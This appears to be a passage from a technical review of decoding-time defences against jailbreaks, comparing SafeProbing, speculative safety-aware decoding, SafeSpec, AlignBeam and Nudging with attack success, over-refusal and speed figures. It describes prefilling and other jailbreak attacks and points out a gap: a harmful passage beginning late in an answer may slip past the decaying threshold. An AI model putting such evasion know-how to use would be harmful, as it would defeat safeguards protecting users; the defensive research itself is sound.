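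The broader results on Qwen2.5 fit this example. AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer automated attack, succeeded 73.3% of the time without a defence and 71.2% with a single check at the end. Checking 5% of steps cut the success rate to 6.9%, and checking 20% cut it to 4.0%. On Mistral, the final check alone cut the success rate from 84.8% to 13.1%, so the advantage of checking earlier varies between models.

Across all seven attacks, SafeProbing lowered the average success rate to 4.9% on Qwen2.5 and 1.8% on Mistral. It wrongly refused 18 harmless XSTest questions on Qwen2.5 and 11 on Mistral. Checking 20% of steps made generation take 1.48 times as long, compared with 1.12 times when checking 5%.

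These figures come from a copy of each model that the researchers had fine-tuned to tell harmful text from harmless text, while the original model wrote the answers. The original models could also do the checking themselves, so much of the ability to detect harmful text was present before the extra training. On three of the attacks, the average success rate on Qwen2.5 was 9.7% with the untuned checker and 6.9% with the tuned one. The difference was larger on Mistral, where the rate was 12.6% with the untuned checker and 2.2% with the tuned one.

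The method depends on its wording. When Zhao, Wang and colleagues replaced "illegal and unethical" with "not allowed and harmful", the average loss on jailbroken answers rose from 0.58 to 4.39, well above the threshold. Some attacks also still worked on other models. With the tuned checker, DRA, which disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it, still succeeded 25% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, 31% on Qwen3-8B and 39% on GLM-4-9B.

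## Speculative safety-aware decoding: a 1.1-billion-parameter model guarding larger ones

SafeDecoding needs a guide as large as the model it protects, and the guide slows generation a little. Wang, Zhu and Cheng tried to remove both drawbacks with speculative safety-aware decoding. Their guide for Llama-2 and Vicuna is TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, which they trained to go back to refusing after a harmful opening. The method gains speed by using speculative sampling, in which a small model writes part of the large model's text.

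### Speculative sampling

A language model needs one forward pass for each token it writes, but it can score all the tokens of an existing text in a single pass. Speculative sampling exploits this difference. A small draft model writes a few tokens, and the large model then runs once over all of them, computing its own distribution at each position. Going from left to right, the software accepts each drafted token with probability

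$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p_{\text{large}}(\text{token})}{p_{\text{draft}}(\text{token})}\right)$$

At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model assigns a higher probability than the draft model does. Each token's chance of being drawn is proportional to that difference. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023), one of the two papers that introduced the technique, proves that the resulting text follows the large model's distribution exactly, apart from rounding in the hardware. With drafts of *K* tokens, each pass of the large model yields between 1 and *K* + 1 tokens.

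Suppose the draft model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.8 and "Sure" 0.2, while the large model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The software accepts a drafted "Sorry" with probability 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, so "Sorry" comes out 0.8 × 0.375 = 30% of the time. The output is "Sure" the other 70% of the time, which matches the large model's own probabilities.

The software accepted half of the drafts in this example. In general, as *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) explains, the acceptance rate is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. Speculative sampling therefore provides a running measure of how much the two models disagree, without extra computation. With greedy decoding, the software accepts a drafted token only if the large model would have picked the same one, as *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative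 Decoding* (2026) describes.

Under exact checking, the draft model has no influence over the content. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this with a 1-billion-parameter draft model trained to prefer harmful answers, which refused only 2% of harmful requests on its own. When it drafted for an ordinary Llama-3.2-3B under greedy decoding, all 4,006 outputs were byte-identical to those produced with a normal draft model.

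Operators can loosen the check to gain speed, but the draft model then affects the output. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six looser rules in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, with Qwen3-0.6B drafting for Qwen3-8B. As judged by GPT-4o-mini, jailbreaks succeeded 10.5% of the time against the large model alone and 80.5% against the small one. Averaged over the looser rules and their settings, the combination kept 78% of the large model's advantage in resisting jailbreaks, which works out to a jailbreak success rate of about 26%. It kept 93% of the advantage in mathematics, so an operator who tested only usefulness could easily miss the loss of jailbreak resistance. Checking only the first token exactly restored resistance to the large model's level, though a Llama pair needed exact checks on the first four.

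### Why plain mixing fails

Wang, Zhu and Cheng deliberately let the small model influence the large one's output to make it safer. They first replaced SafeDecoding's full-size expert with TinyLlama and mixed its probabilities with the large model's at every token. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, a guidance weight high enough to stop prefilling attacks badly damaged the model's performance on mathematics, and a lower weight left it open to the attacks.

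This table uses made-up probabilities to illustrate the difficulty. The first two rows are competing tokens in a mathematics answer, and the last two are competing tokens after a harmful opening. The scores are calculated with SafeDecoding's mixing formula.

| Next token | Large model | Small model | Score at α = 0.3 | Score at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
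| Wrong number | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Continue the harmful answer | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Turn to a refusal | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

With a fixed weight of 0.3 on the small model, the combined model gets the sum right but continues the harmful answer, while a weight of 0.8 makes it refuse but also get the sum wrong. The small model, TinyLlama, disagrees strongly with the large one on both prompts, and a fixed weight gives its bad arithmetic as much influence as its good refusal. Proxy-tuning is less prone to this problem than plain mixing because it subtracts an untuned small model, which cancels many of the weaknesses that the two small models share.

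SafeDecoding's candidate list makes the problem worse. It already excludes refusal words that the large model ranks too low, and now it can also exclude a correct number that TinyLlama ranks too low.

### The match ratio

The solution was to use two mixing rules and switch between them. The signal for switching is the match ratio, which the software computes over each block of seven output tokens:

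$$\beta = \frac{\text{tokens that the small model drafted and the combined distribution confirmed}}{7}$$

Here the software checks each draft against the mixture of the two models, whereas ordinary speculative sampling checks it against the large model alone. Wang, Zhu and Cheng found that the average match ratio was clearly higher for GSM8K mathematics problems than for harmful requests with prefilled answers, especially early in the answer. The gap narrowed as the text grew longer.

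When the ratio is high, the software uses the intersection rule, which limits the candidates to tokens near the top of both models' rankings, with α set to 0.3 for the Llama-2 models. If none of the large model's few highest-ranked tokens is among the candidates, the software uses the large model's top ten instead, which keeps the correct number in the example above available.

When the ratio is low, it uses the union rule, which merges the top ten tokens of each model and raises α to 0.8. A refusal word then stays available even if the large model ranks it hundredth. (The paper's pseudocode has the comparison backwards, choosing the intersection when the ratio is low, but the text and the diagram both give the direction described here.)

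The match ratio measures disagreement, which is only loosely related to harm. If both models fail to detect a disguised harmful request, they agree and the guard stays off. A mathematics problem that is too hard for TinyLlama can lower the ratio and switch on the union rule just where TinyLlama is least reliable.

### A harmless request and a suspect one

The example below uses the paper's settings for Llama-2, but the words and match counts are invented. Every answer starts under the intersection rule with a threshold of 0.6. TinyLlama drafts three tokens at a time, and decoding is greedy.

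Suppose a user asks how to boil eggs.

1. TinyLlama drafts "Place the egg". Llama-2 scores all three positions in one pass, and the combined choice is "Place", "the" and "eggs". The software keeps the first two tokens and replaces the third.
2. TinyLlama drafts "in a pot", and all three tokens match.
3. The next draft begins with "of", which also matches and completes the block of seven.
4. Six of the seven tokens matched, so the ratio is 0.86. The software stays with the intersection rule and lowers the threshold to 0.5.

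Llama-2 needed three passes to produce those seven tokens, where ordinary generation needs seven.

Now suppose the request is harmful and the attacker has prefilled ten tokens of a compliant answer.

1. TinyLlama drafts the start of a refusal, while Llama-2 strongly favours continuing. With the probabilities in the table, continuing wins by 0.66 to 0.25. The software rejects the first drafted token and discards the other two, so this pass yields a single token.
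2. TinyLlama drafts again from the longer text. By the end of the block only two of the seven tokens have matched, perhaps common words such as "the".
3. The ratio is 0.29, so the software switches to the union rule. The refusal now wins by 0.64 to 0.26.

The large model can therefore add up to seven tokens of harmful text before the stronger rule takes effect. The answer has already begun by then, so TinyLlama needs training to refuse partway through.

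At α = 0.8, TinyLlama supplies four fifths of the mixture, so its drafts will usually match. The ratio then rises, and the next check probably restores the intersection rule. By then the text contains the start of a refusal, which Llama-2 tends to continue. If Llama-2 goes back to the harmful answer, the ratio should fall and trigger the union rule again.

The threshold drops by 0.1 whenever a check leaves the rule unchanged, and returns to 0.6 after a switch. Wang, Zhu and Cheng lower it because the models naturally agree more as the text grows. But after six blocks (42 tokens) without a switch, the threshold is zero and almost nothing can turn the union rule on. The defense would therefore be much weaker against a harmful passage that begins late in an innocent-looking answer. The prefilling tests can't detect this weakness because they put the harmful text at the beginning.

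### Results under prefilling

The tests used 330 harmful instructions from a benchmark called HEx-PHI, each paired with a harmful answer that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 had written. The first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of that answer became the start of the target's reply. Qwen-max judged the results, rating each from 1 (harmless) to 5. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned some of the large models directly, using the same kind of recovery training as TinyLlama's. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

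| Target | Prefilled tokens | No defence | SafeDecoding | Small guide | Direct fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10 | 33.0 | 33.9 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 40 | 34.5 | 33.3 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 10 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 3.3 | – |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 27.9 | 30.3 | 8.2 | – |
| Vicuna-7B | 10 | 68.2 | 64.5 | 10.9 | 20.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 40 | 65.8 | 65.2 | 14.5 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 46.7 | – | 2.5 | 0.9 |
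| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 50.2 | – | 4.7 | 2.4 |

SafeDecoding made almost no difference against prefilling. Its expert model had learned to refuse at the start of an answer, but with prefilling, the two tokens that SafeDecoding steers come in the middle of the answer.

The small guide blocked most of the attacks that succeeded without it, on every target. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced the attack success rate almost as much as direct fine-tuning did. With 40 prefilled tokens, the success rates were nearly equal, but the average harm rating was 1.85 with the guide and 1.54 after fine-tuning. The guided model may have written more harmful text before it recovered because of the seven-token delay.

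On Vicuna, the guide did better than direct fine-tuning at all three lengths. Wang, Zhu and Cheng attribute this to Vicuna's weaker original safety. The guidance weight may matter too. They set α to 2 for Vicuna's union rule, which can make the mixture more likely to refuse than TinyLlama itself. This is hard to check because the paper gives no score for TinyLlama alone.

The paper reports conflicting results for Llama-2-7B with 20 prefilled tokens at the default setting. The main results give a success rate of 5.76% and a harm rating of 1.56, while the table comparing guidance weights gives 4.50% and 1.28. The lower figures are identical to those in the main results for the directly fine-tuned model, so someone probably copied the wrong row. The higher figures also fit the surrounding results, since with them the success rate falls steadily from 6.36% to 5.76%, 5.45% and 5.15% as the union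 rule's α rises from 0.6 to 0.8, 1.5 and 2. The error makes the default look slightly better than it was, but changes little else.

The guide did less well against attacks that rewrite the prompt. On Vicuna, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 80% to 18%, GCG's from 86% to 10% and DeepInception's from 58% to 8%. SafeDecoding reduced them to 4%, 0% and 0%. Wang, Zhu and Cheng suspect that this is because TinyLlama's conversational style differs too much from Vicuna's. Timing is another likely reason. These attacks don't dictate the opening of the answer, where SafeDecoding intervenes most strongly, while the match ratio can't be calculated until seven tokens have been written.

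### What the guard costs

The clearest loss was in mathematics. These are the GSM8K scores:

| Target | No defence | SafeDecoding | Small guide | Direct fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 15.9 | 14.6 | 13.7 | 11.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 32.3 | 31.5 | 26.5 | – |
| Vicuna-7B | 24.6 | 15.5 | 22.4 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8 | – | 75.2 | 10.3 |

Llama-2-13B lost 5.8 points, or 18% of its score, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the method preserves the original model's capability. Llama-2-7B lost 14% of its score, Vicuna 9% and Llama-3.1 8%. TinyLlama is very poor at these problems, so its guidance could lower the score of the better Llama-2 model by more. Llama-3.1's guide was Llama-3.2-1B, which solved 41% of a GSM8K sample in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A more capable guide probably reduces the loss, though four models are too few to establish that.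 The researchers say they scored GSM8K with ROUGE-1, which measures shared words and is an odd choice for arithmetic, so these numbers may not be comparable with accuracies reported elsewhere.

Direct fine-tuning harmed performance far more, and Llama-3.1's math score fell from 81.8 to 10.3. A drop that large suggests a general problem with the training. More careful fine-tuning might perform much better, so the comparison probably overstates the guide model's advantage.

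Ratings of ordinary answers changed less. On Just-Eval, which rates qualities such as clarity and depth, the Llama-2 and Vicuna scores fell by less than 4%. Llama-3.1's helpfulness score fell by 7%, from 4.23 to 3.93 out of 5.

The guide did best on over-refusal. When a language model judged the answers to XSTest's safe questions, Llama-2-7B wrongly refused 20.8% with the guide and 20.0% without a defence. Direct fine-tuning raised the rate to 29.6%, about as much as SafeDecoding did. When phrase matching was used instead, the rate rose from 26.8% to 30.4% with the guide, 49.2% after fine-tuning and 65.6% with SafeDecoding. The switch explains much of the difference, because the match ratio stays high on a safe question that both models would answer, so the union rule is never used.

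Generation also became faster, with the time per token falling by 8% on Vicuna, 11% on Llama-2-7B and 29% on Llama-2-13B. SafeDecoding increased it by 2% to 7%. The speedup grows with the size of the target model because each avoided pass would have taken longer. The timings came from only 50 prompts, a mixture of attacks and ordinary questions. Answers to attacks should speed up less than answers to harmless questions, since every rejected draft wastes computation.

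### Larger targets

Wang, Zhu and Cheng lacked the hardware to test models larger than 13 billion parameters, and the Llama-3.1 test in their appendix used an 8B model. They expect a guide to work for any target with the same vocabulary, but pairing a 1.1B guide with a 70B target would widen the gap in ability that made plain mixing fail.

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different design at that scale. The draft model writes a whole step of the answer. The large model scores the step's quality while a small classifier, trained on the large model's internal activations, estimates how safe the step is. If that estimate is too low, the software deletes the step, inserts a reminder to check for harm, has the draft model write 20 alternatives and keeps the safest.

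They compared it with SafeDecoding and SecDecoding on seven jailbreaks, most of them newer than those in the SafeDecoding paper. Speed is relative to ordinary generation, on harmless problems:

| Target | Defence | Average attack success (%) | Over-refusal on XSTest (%) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 65 | 1 | 1.00× |
| Qwen3-32B | SafeDecoding | 32 | 20 | 0.82× |
| Qwen3-32B | SecDecoding | 22 | 42 | 0.61× |
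| Qwen3-32B | SafeSpec | 7 | 10 | 2.06× |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | None | 51 | 3 | 1.00× |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | SafeDecoding | 9 | 16 | 0.78× |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | SecDecoding | 53 | 3 | 0.57× |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | SafeSpec | 7 | 12 | 1.76× |

SecDecoding, which steers with a pair of small models, had no effect on the 70B model and made the 32B model refuse far too often. Wang, Liu and colleagues report a speedup of up to 1.5 times when they combine it with speculative decoding, in contrast to its speed here.

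SafeSpec's classifier raises many false alarms. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues made the software refuse at every alarm, attack success on Qwen3-32B fell to 1%, but over-refusal rose to 73%. When the software instead rewrote the suspect step, over-refusal fell to 10%. Speculative safety-aware decoding similarly allows for noise in its match ratio. A low ratio only changes how the software mixes the two models, so a harmless question that triggers a false alarm can still get an answer.

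## AlignBeam: lending refusals between models with different vocabularies

Speculative safety-aware decoding, SafeDecoding and the original form of proxy-tuning all need a guide and a target with the same vocabulary. This rules out many useful pairs. A hospital might run a medical model built on Llama, while the best small safety-trained model it can find is a Qwen model, which divides text into different tokens. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) developed AlignBeam for such cases. It translates the guide's predictions into the target's vocabulary for the first few tokens of an answer.

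### How specialist models lose refusals

Fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, but the effect depends heavily on the data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained eight aligned chat models on five harmless datasets. Another language model judged how often the fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests. Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, raised compliance by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models. The math problems in GSM8K and the medical questions in MedQA mostly changed it by a few points, although GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B.

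Medical training weakened safety more in some other tests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on MedQA substantially weakened refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Cao and colleagues' runs, the same model still complied with less than 2% of harmful requests after training on MedQA, so the training settings probably matter too. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that the medical models Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe had become less safe, while UltraMedical had become safer.

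Sometimes the weakness appears only under attack. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested medical, legal and financial versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. All three refused each of 100 plain AdvBench requests, but GCG attacks succeeded between 31% and 66% of the time. The paper gives no matching figures for the original chat model, which may already have had some of this weakness.

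The models in AlignBeam's main tests are poor examples of lost refusals. Chawla and colleagues describe three of the five as specialists whose fine-tuning eroded their safety. But the medical one, John Snow Labs' *JSL-MedLlama-3-8B-v2.0*, started from the Llama-3 base model, not the aligned version. The finance model is probably the one from *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024), which was made by continuing the pretraining of Llama-3-8B. According to AlignBeam's appendix, the mathematics model had no safety training. The other two are ordinary base models. In the main results, then, the guide supplies refusals that the targets probably never learned, much as in proxy-tuning.

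### Translating the guide's tokens

At each guided step, the software takes the guide's 50 most probable tokens, converts each one to text, and splits that text with the target's tokenizer. If the result is a single target token, the software uses SafeDecoding's formula to mix the two models' probabilities for it. The default α is 0.5, which gives a simple average. The software then rescales the results so they add up to 1. When the vocabularies differ, about 12% of the guide's tokens turn into two or more target tokens. By default, the software drops these, but an alternative rule keeps the first piece of each.

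*SharedSAE* (2026) gives a simple example of such a mismatch: one model may have "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Suppose the guide is the first kind of model and the target the second. A user asks when the Berlin Wall fell, and the answer so far is "The Wall fell in". With invented probabilities and α = 0.5, the translation works like this:

| Guide's token | Guide's probability | In the target's vocabulary | Target's probability for the first piece | Result, default rule | Result, first-piece rule |
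|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 0.60 | 198 + 9 | 0.50 | dropped | 0.56 |
| November | 0.30 | November | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| late | 0.10 | late | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Both models give a higher probability to starting with the year, but the default rule prevents this because none of the guide's tokens translates to "198" alone. This does no harm here, since the answer can still continue with "November 1989". More generally, a token outside the guide's top 50 gets no score even if the target gives it a high probability. The guide might therefore exclude a technical term that only the specialist model rates as likely.

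Other methods handle different vocabularies with less loss. Hayase and colleagues' byte-level version of proxy-tuning avoids the vocabulary mismatch, and *Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses the same approach to reduce copyright risk. *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (2025) searches for tokens from both models that agree on the text. AlignBeam's translation is cruder, but it affects only the opening of an answer.

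The main tests also do little to test the translation between vocabularies. Three of the four targets with a different vocabulary are Llama-3 models, and *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) measured an exact token match rate of 92.5% between Qwen and Llama. With the finance model, every translation rule gave identical results. The choice of rule mattered for DeepSeek-Math, the one target from another family. Its refusal rate on AdvBench was 80.6% with the default rule and 93.8% with the first-piece rule.

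### Choosing among three continuations

The software starts three answers, using the three highest-scoring first tokens. It extends each answer to six tokens, always choosing the token with the highest mixed score. The target then finishes all three answers alone. A judge model rates each from 1 to 5 for harm, and the user gets the one rated least harmful.

DeepSeek-Math needed 20 mixed tokens because with six it often began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. Using 20 made this less common but didn't eliminate it. Another safeguard limits how much the target can add after a standard refusal phrase, since a base model has never learned what should follow one. This limit may also cut off some answers before they turn harmful, which would improve the test scores.

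### Results on five models

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was both the guide and the judge that chose among continuations. Chawla and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of 22 phrases, including ordinary words such as "illegal" and "harmful". These are the refusal rates, in per cent:

| Target | AdvBench, alone | AdvBench, guided | HarmBench, alone | HarmBench, guided | WildJailbreak, alone | WildJailbreak, guided |
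|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 | 94.4 | 15.0 | 79.6 | 13.3 | 19.7 |
| MedLlama-3-8B | 40.2 | 91.7 | 16.8 | 78.4 | 14.1 | 16.2 |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6 | 94.8 | 23.4 | 79.6 | 42.7 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.2 | 80.6 | 12.6 | 63.5 | 11.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 91.9 | 95.8 | 61.7 | 80.8 | 16.1 | 20.9 |
| Average | 38.1 | 91.5 | 25.9 | 76.4 | 19.5 | 21.0 |

The same 3B guide also worked on the 70B version of the Llama-3.1 base model, raising its AdvBench refusal rate from 16.4% to 87.3%.

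Guidance raised the share of safe AdvBench responses by 53 points when measured by phrase matching, but by only 31 points when measured by the HarmBench classifier, which rated 66.5% of the unguided responses and 97.2% of the guided ones harmless. This contradicts the paper's claim that phrase matching is conservative and gives a lower bound on the gain. The classifier's gain is smaller mainly because unguided base models often wrote incoherent text, which is harmless but doesn't count as a refusal. Phrase matching can also miss nearly all the refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the guide, phrase matching found refusals in only 7.1% of AdvBench responses, although the classifier rated 99.6% of them harmless.

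### Disguised requests

AlignBeam barely helped on WildJailbreak, a dataset introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). The dataset's harmful test requests are disguised with tactics people have used on real chatbots. The average refusal rate rose by 1.5 points, and the finance model's fell by 9.5. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the finance model was still refusing, but in words missing from the phrase list, and they say its score from the automatic judge rose to 41.4%. But their full results give 43.2% without the guide, so this score also fell.

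The AlignBeam paper attributes this to the short guided opening, since a disguised request may lead to harmful text only later in the answer. That may be part of the reason, but DeepSeek-Math had 20 guided tokens and gained only 3.5 points. The disguises may also fool the guide. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model from the guide's family, answered 94.8% of AdvBench requests safely, but only 35.4% when the requests came with jailbreaks. A WildJailbreak score for the guide alone would help separate the two explanations, but the AlignBeam paper doesn't give one.

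### Over-refusal and other costs

Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on XSTest rose from 5.6% to 40.0%, which Chawla and colleagues report as over-refusal. But *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) pairs 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones that a model should refuse, and Chawla and colleagues ran all 450. A 40% rate means 180 refusals, all of which could in principle have been correct. The figure is also unstable, since another run with the same main settings gave 24.4%.

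*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) provides clearer evidence of over-refusal. On its hard set of safe prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 11.0% to 22.3%. On the harmless requests in JailbreakBench, it rose from 10% to 26%. OR-Bench also includes toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. Chawla and colleagues mistook these for questions the model should answer, so they counted a rise in refusals from 12.3% to 56.8% as a drawback when it was mostly an improvement.

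A smaller guide made over-refusal worse. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base as the target, a 0.5B guide led the model to refuse 62.8% of OR-Bench's hard safe prompts, compared with 41.1% for a 7B guide. Both guides raised the refusal rate on AdvBench above 97%.

The paper reports almost no loss of specialist ability. DeepSeek-Math's GSM8K score fell from 77.0% to 76.6%, and the medical model's MedQA score from 13.1% to 12.7%. But these tests used a single continuation, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the guide, so they don't measure how the safety settings affect that ability. Both MedQA scores are also below what guessing among four or five options would get, so the medical model had little ability to lose on that test. With the safety settings, answers took 4.6 to 6.6 times as long to generate.

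### Where the refusals come from

Chawla and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with different numbers of mixed steps, keeping α at 0.85. Choosing among three starting tokens, with no further mixed steps, raised AdvBench refusals from 17.5% to 30.4%. Three mixed steps raised them to 92.7%. Going from three steps to 20 raised them only slightly more, to 97.3%, but also increased refusals on OR-Bench's hard safe prompts from 22.7% to 32.4%.

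They also replaced the aligned guide with its base version, and in a separate test replaced the guide with a fixed opening. The opening was "I cannot comply with that request because", after which the target continued alone. These are the refusal rates, in per cent:

| Set-up | AdvBench | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench, hard safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 17.5 | 15.0 | 10.9 | 11.0 |
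| Unaligned guide | 69.4 | 52.1 | 35.2 | 25.4 |
| Aligned guide | 94.4 | 79.6 | 61.4 | 22.3 |
| Fixed opening | 97.7 | 82.0 | 63.0 | 23.7 |

The unaligned guide produced about two thirds of the gain on AdvBench and half of it on SORRY-Bench. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the search over three continuations, but their other tests make that unlikely. The search achieved little without mixed steps, and removing the judge while keeping the mixing raised AdvBench refusals from 94.4% to 97.9%.

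A better explanation is that the Qwen base model can itself produce refusals. Qwen3-8B-Base refused 91.9% of AdvBench requests with no guide, perhaps because recent pretraining data contains many chatbot answers. The guide also receives a short safety prompt in the main experiments. Without that prompt, even the aligned guide's HarmBench refusal rate fell from 80.2% to 66.5%. The "unaligned" guide may therefore still have had some tendency to refuse.

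On plain harmful requests, a single fixed opening sentence worked at least as well as AlignBeam's guide, translation and judge. It did slightly better than AlignBeam on every harmful set in the table, with similar over-refusal. It was also faster, though it still took 2.4 to 3.2 times as long as ordinary generation. The HarmBench classifier rated 99.0% of its AdvBench responses harmless, compared with 98.3% for AlignBeam.

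Starting every response with the same refusal would still make a poor product. A user with a harmless question would see a refusal first and often a normal answer after it. The 23.7% in the table would understate this nuisance if, as it appears, the researchers checked only the text after the opening. The opening contains "I cannot", one of the 22 phrases, so every response would have counted as a refusal if they had included it. A guide can at least respond differently to harmless requests.

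### Are refusals a property of the weights?

Chawla and colleagues conclude that safety alignment is "not an intrinsic property of a model's weights", because a guide can provide it during decoding. For plain requests, a guide can supply refusals that the target lacks. But those refusals still come from training stored in the guide's weights, and the target has to be able to continue them.

The guide protected the base model less well against disguised requests than safety training did. On WildJailbreak, the automatic judge gave the guided Llama-3.1-8B base model a score of 30.1%, while the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 62.2% without a guide. Adding the guide to the Instruct model lowered its score to 52.0%, probably because the guide handles such requests less well than the Instruct model does.

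The paper includes one model that was aligned before its specialist training, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tuned on wealth-management conversations. The tuning lowered its judged safety on SORRY-Bench from 83.6% to 75.7%, and AlignBeam raised it to 85.0%. On WildJailbreak, however, AlignBeam damaged refusals that were still working, and the tuned model's score fell from 81.4% to 62.9%.

Cao and colleagues found direct evidence that fine-tuned weights keep part of what safety training relies on. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in each original chat model. They then applied these probes, without retraining, to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version, including one that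 complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

The change appeared at the last token before the answer, where the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. Although probes can't show whether a model uses the information in its activations, the result suggests that these models still detected the harm but no longer reliably refused. That would help explain why guiding the first few tokens can be enough.

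Chhabra and colleagues restore refusals by editing the fine-tuned model's weights, without further training. They take the direction in the original chat model's activations that is associated with refusing and strengthen it in the fine-tuned model. On a finance version of Gemma-2-9B, this cut the GCG attack's success rate from 66% to 1% and raised refusals of harmless instructions by 1.3 points. It worked much less well on the legal and financial versions of Llama-2, where GCG still succeeded 43% and 47% of the time.

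## Nudging and BlendIn: guidance only where the large model is unsure

AlignBeam and SafeDecoding guide a set number of tokens at the start of an answer, whether or not the large model is unsure. Nudging, which Fei and colleagues developed as a rival to proxy-tuning, guides the large model only where its token probabilities indicate that it is unsure. A large base model writes the answer, but when its highest next-token probability falls below a threshold, typically 0.3 or 0.4, a small aligned model supplies the next word. The base model then continues.

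In one of the paper's examples, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, 26 of them get called back, and the question is how many didn't make it. Llama-2-70B on its own answers 21 without showing any working. With Llama-2-13B-Chat as the guide, the answer opens with "Sure, I'd". A later nudge of "So, let's" leads the base model to work through the problem step by step and reach the correct answer, 17.

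The guide supplies a whole word because the large model can complete a fragment badly. Given the token "Sure", Llama-2 tended to complete it as "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer. Exchanging words as plain text also allows models with different vocabularies to be combined. The guide also determines when the answer ends, since base models often continue past it and generate further questions. At each nudge, the guide drafts up to 16 tokens. If the draft reaches the end of the answer, the software keeps all of it and stops. Otherwise, it keeps only the first word.

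### Where base and aligned models disagree

Nudging assumes that a base model is unsure at the positions where alignment would change its output, and that a small aligned model would write roughly what a large aligned model would at those positions. Fei and colleagues tested both assumptions on 200 questions each from GSM8K, MMLU and a set of open-ended instructions. They had an aligned model write the answers and computed its base version's next-token distribution at every position. They called a position alignment-related if the aligned model's top token ranked fourth or lower in the base model's distribution.

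With Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, when the base model's top probability was below 0.1, its first choice differed from the aligned model's more than 90% of the time. The top probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of all positions, but these included over 80% of the alignment-related ones. With a threshold of 0.5, Nudging does not intervene at the remaining alignment-related positions, up to a fifth of them, where the base model was fairly confident of something the aligned model would not have written.

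The second assumption held less consistently across model families. At alignment-related positions, the large aligned model's first choice was among the small aligned model's top three 65% to 83% of the time for Llama-2 and 58% to 88% for Gemma-2, but only 38% to 47% for OLMo. This test is lenient, because nudging uses only the guide's first choice. Nudging still worked on OLMo. The guide apparently doesn't have to match the large aligned model closely, because many different opening words can lead into a proper answer.

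### What a few words achieve

These are average scores over 11 benchmarks of mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles and knowledge, in per cent:

| Family | Large base model | Small aligned guide | Nudged base model | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B, guide 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27B, guide 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B, guide 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

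Nudging narrowly beats direct tuning on Llama-2 only because of one test, in which the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone. Aligned models tend to answer that the chance is 50%. Without that test, the large aligned model scores 58.6 and Nudging scores 57.9. With or without it, guidance from a small model provides nearly all of the benefit of tuning a model ten times its size.

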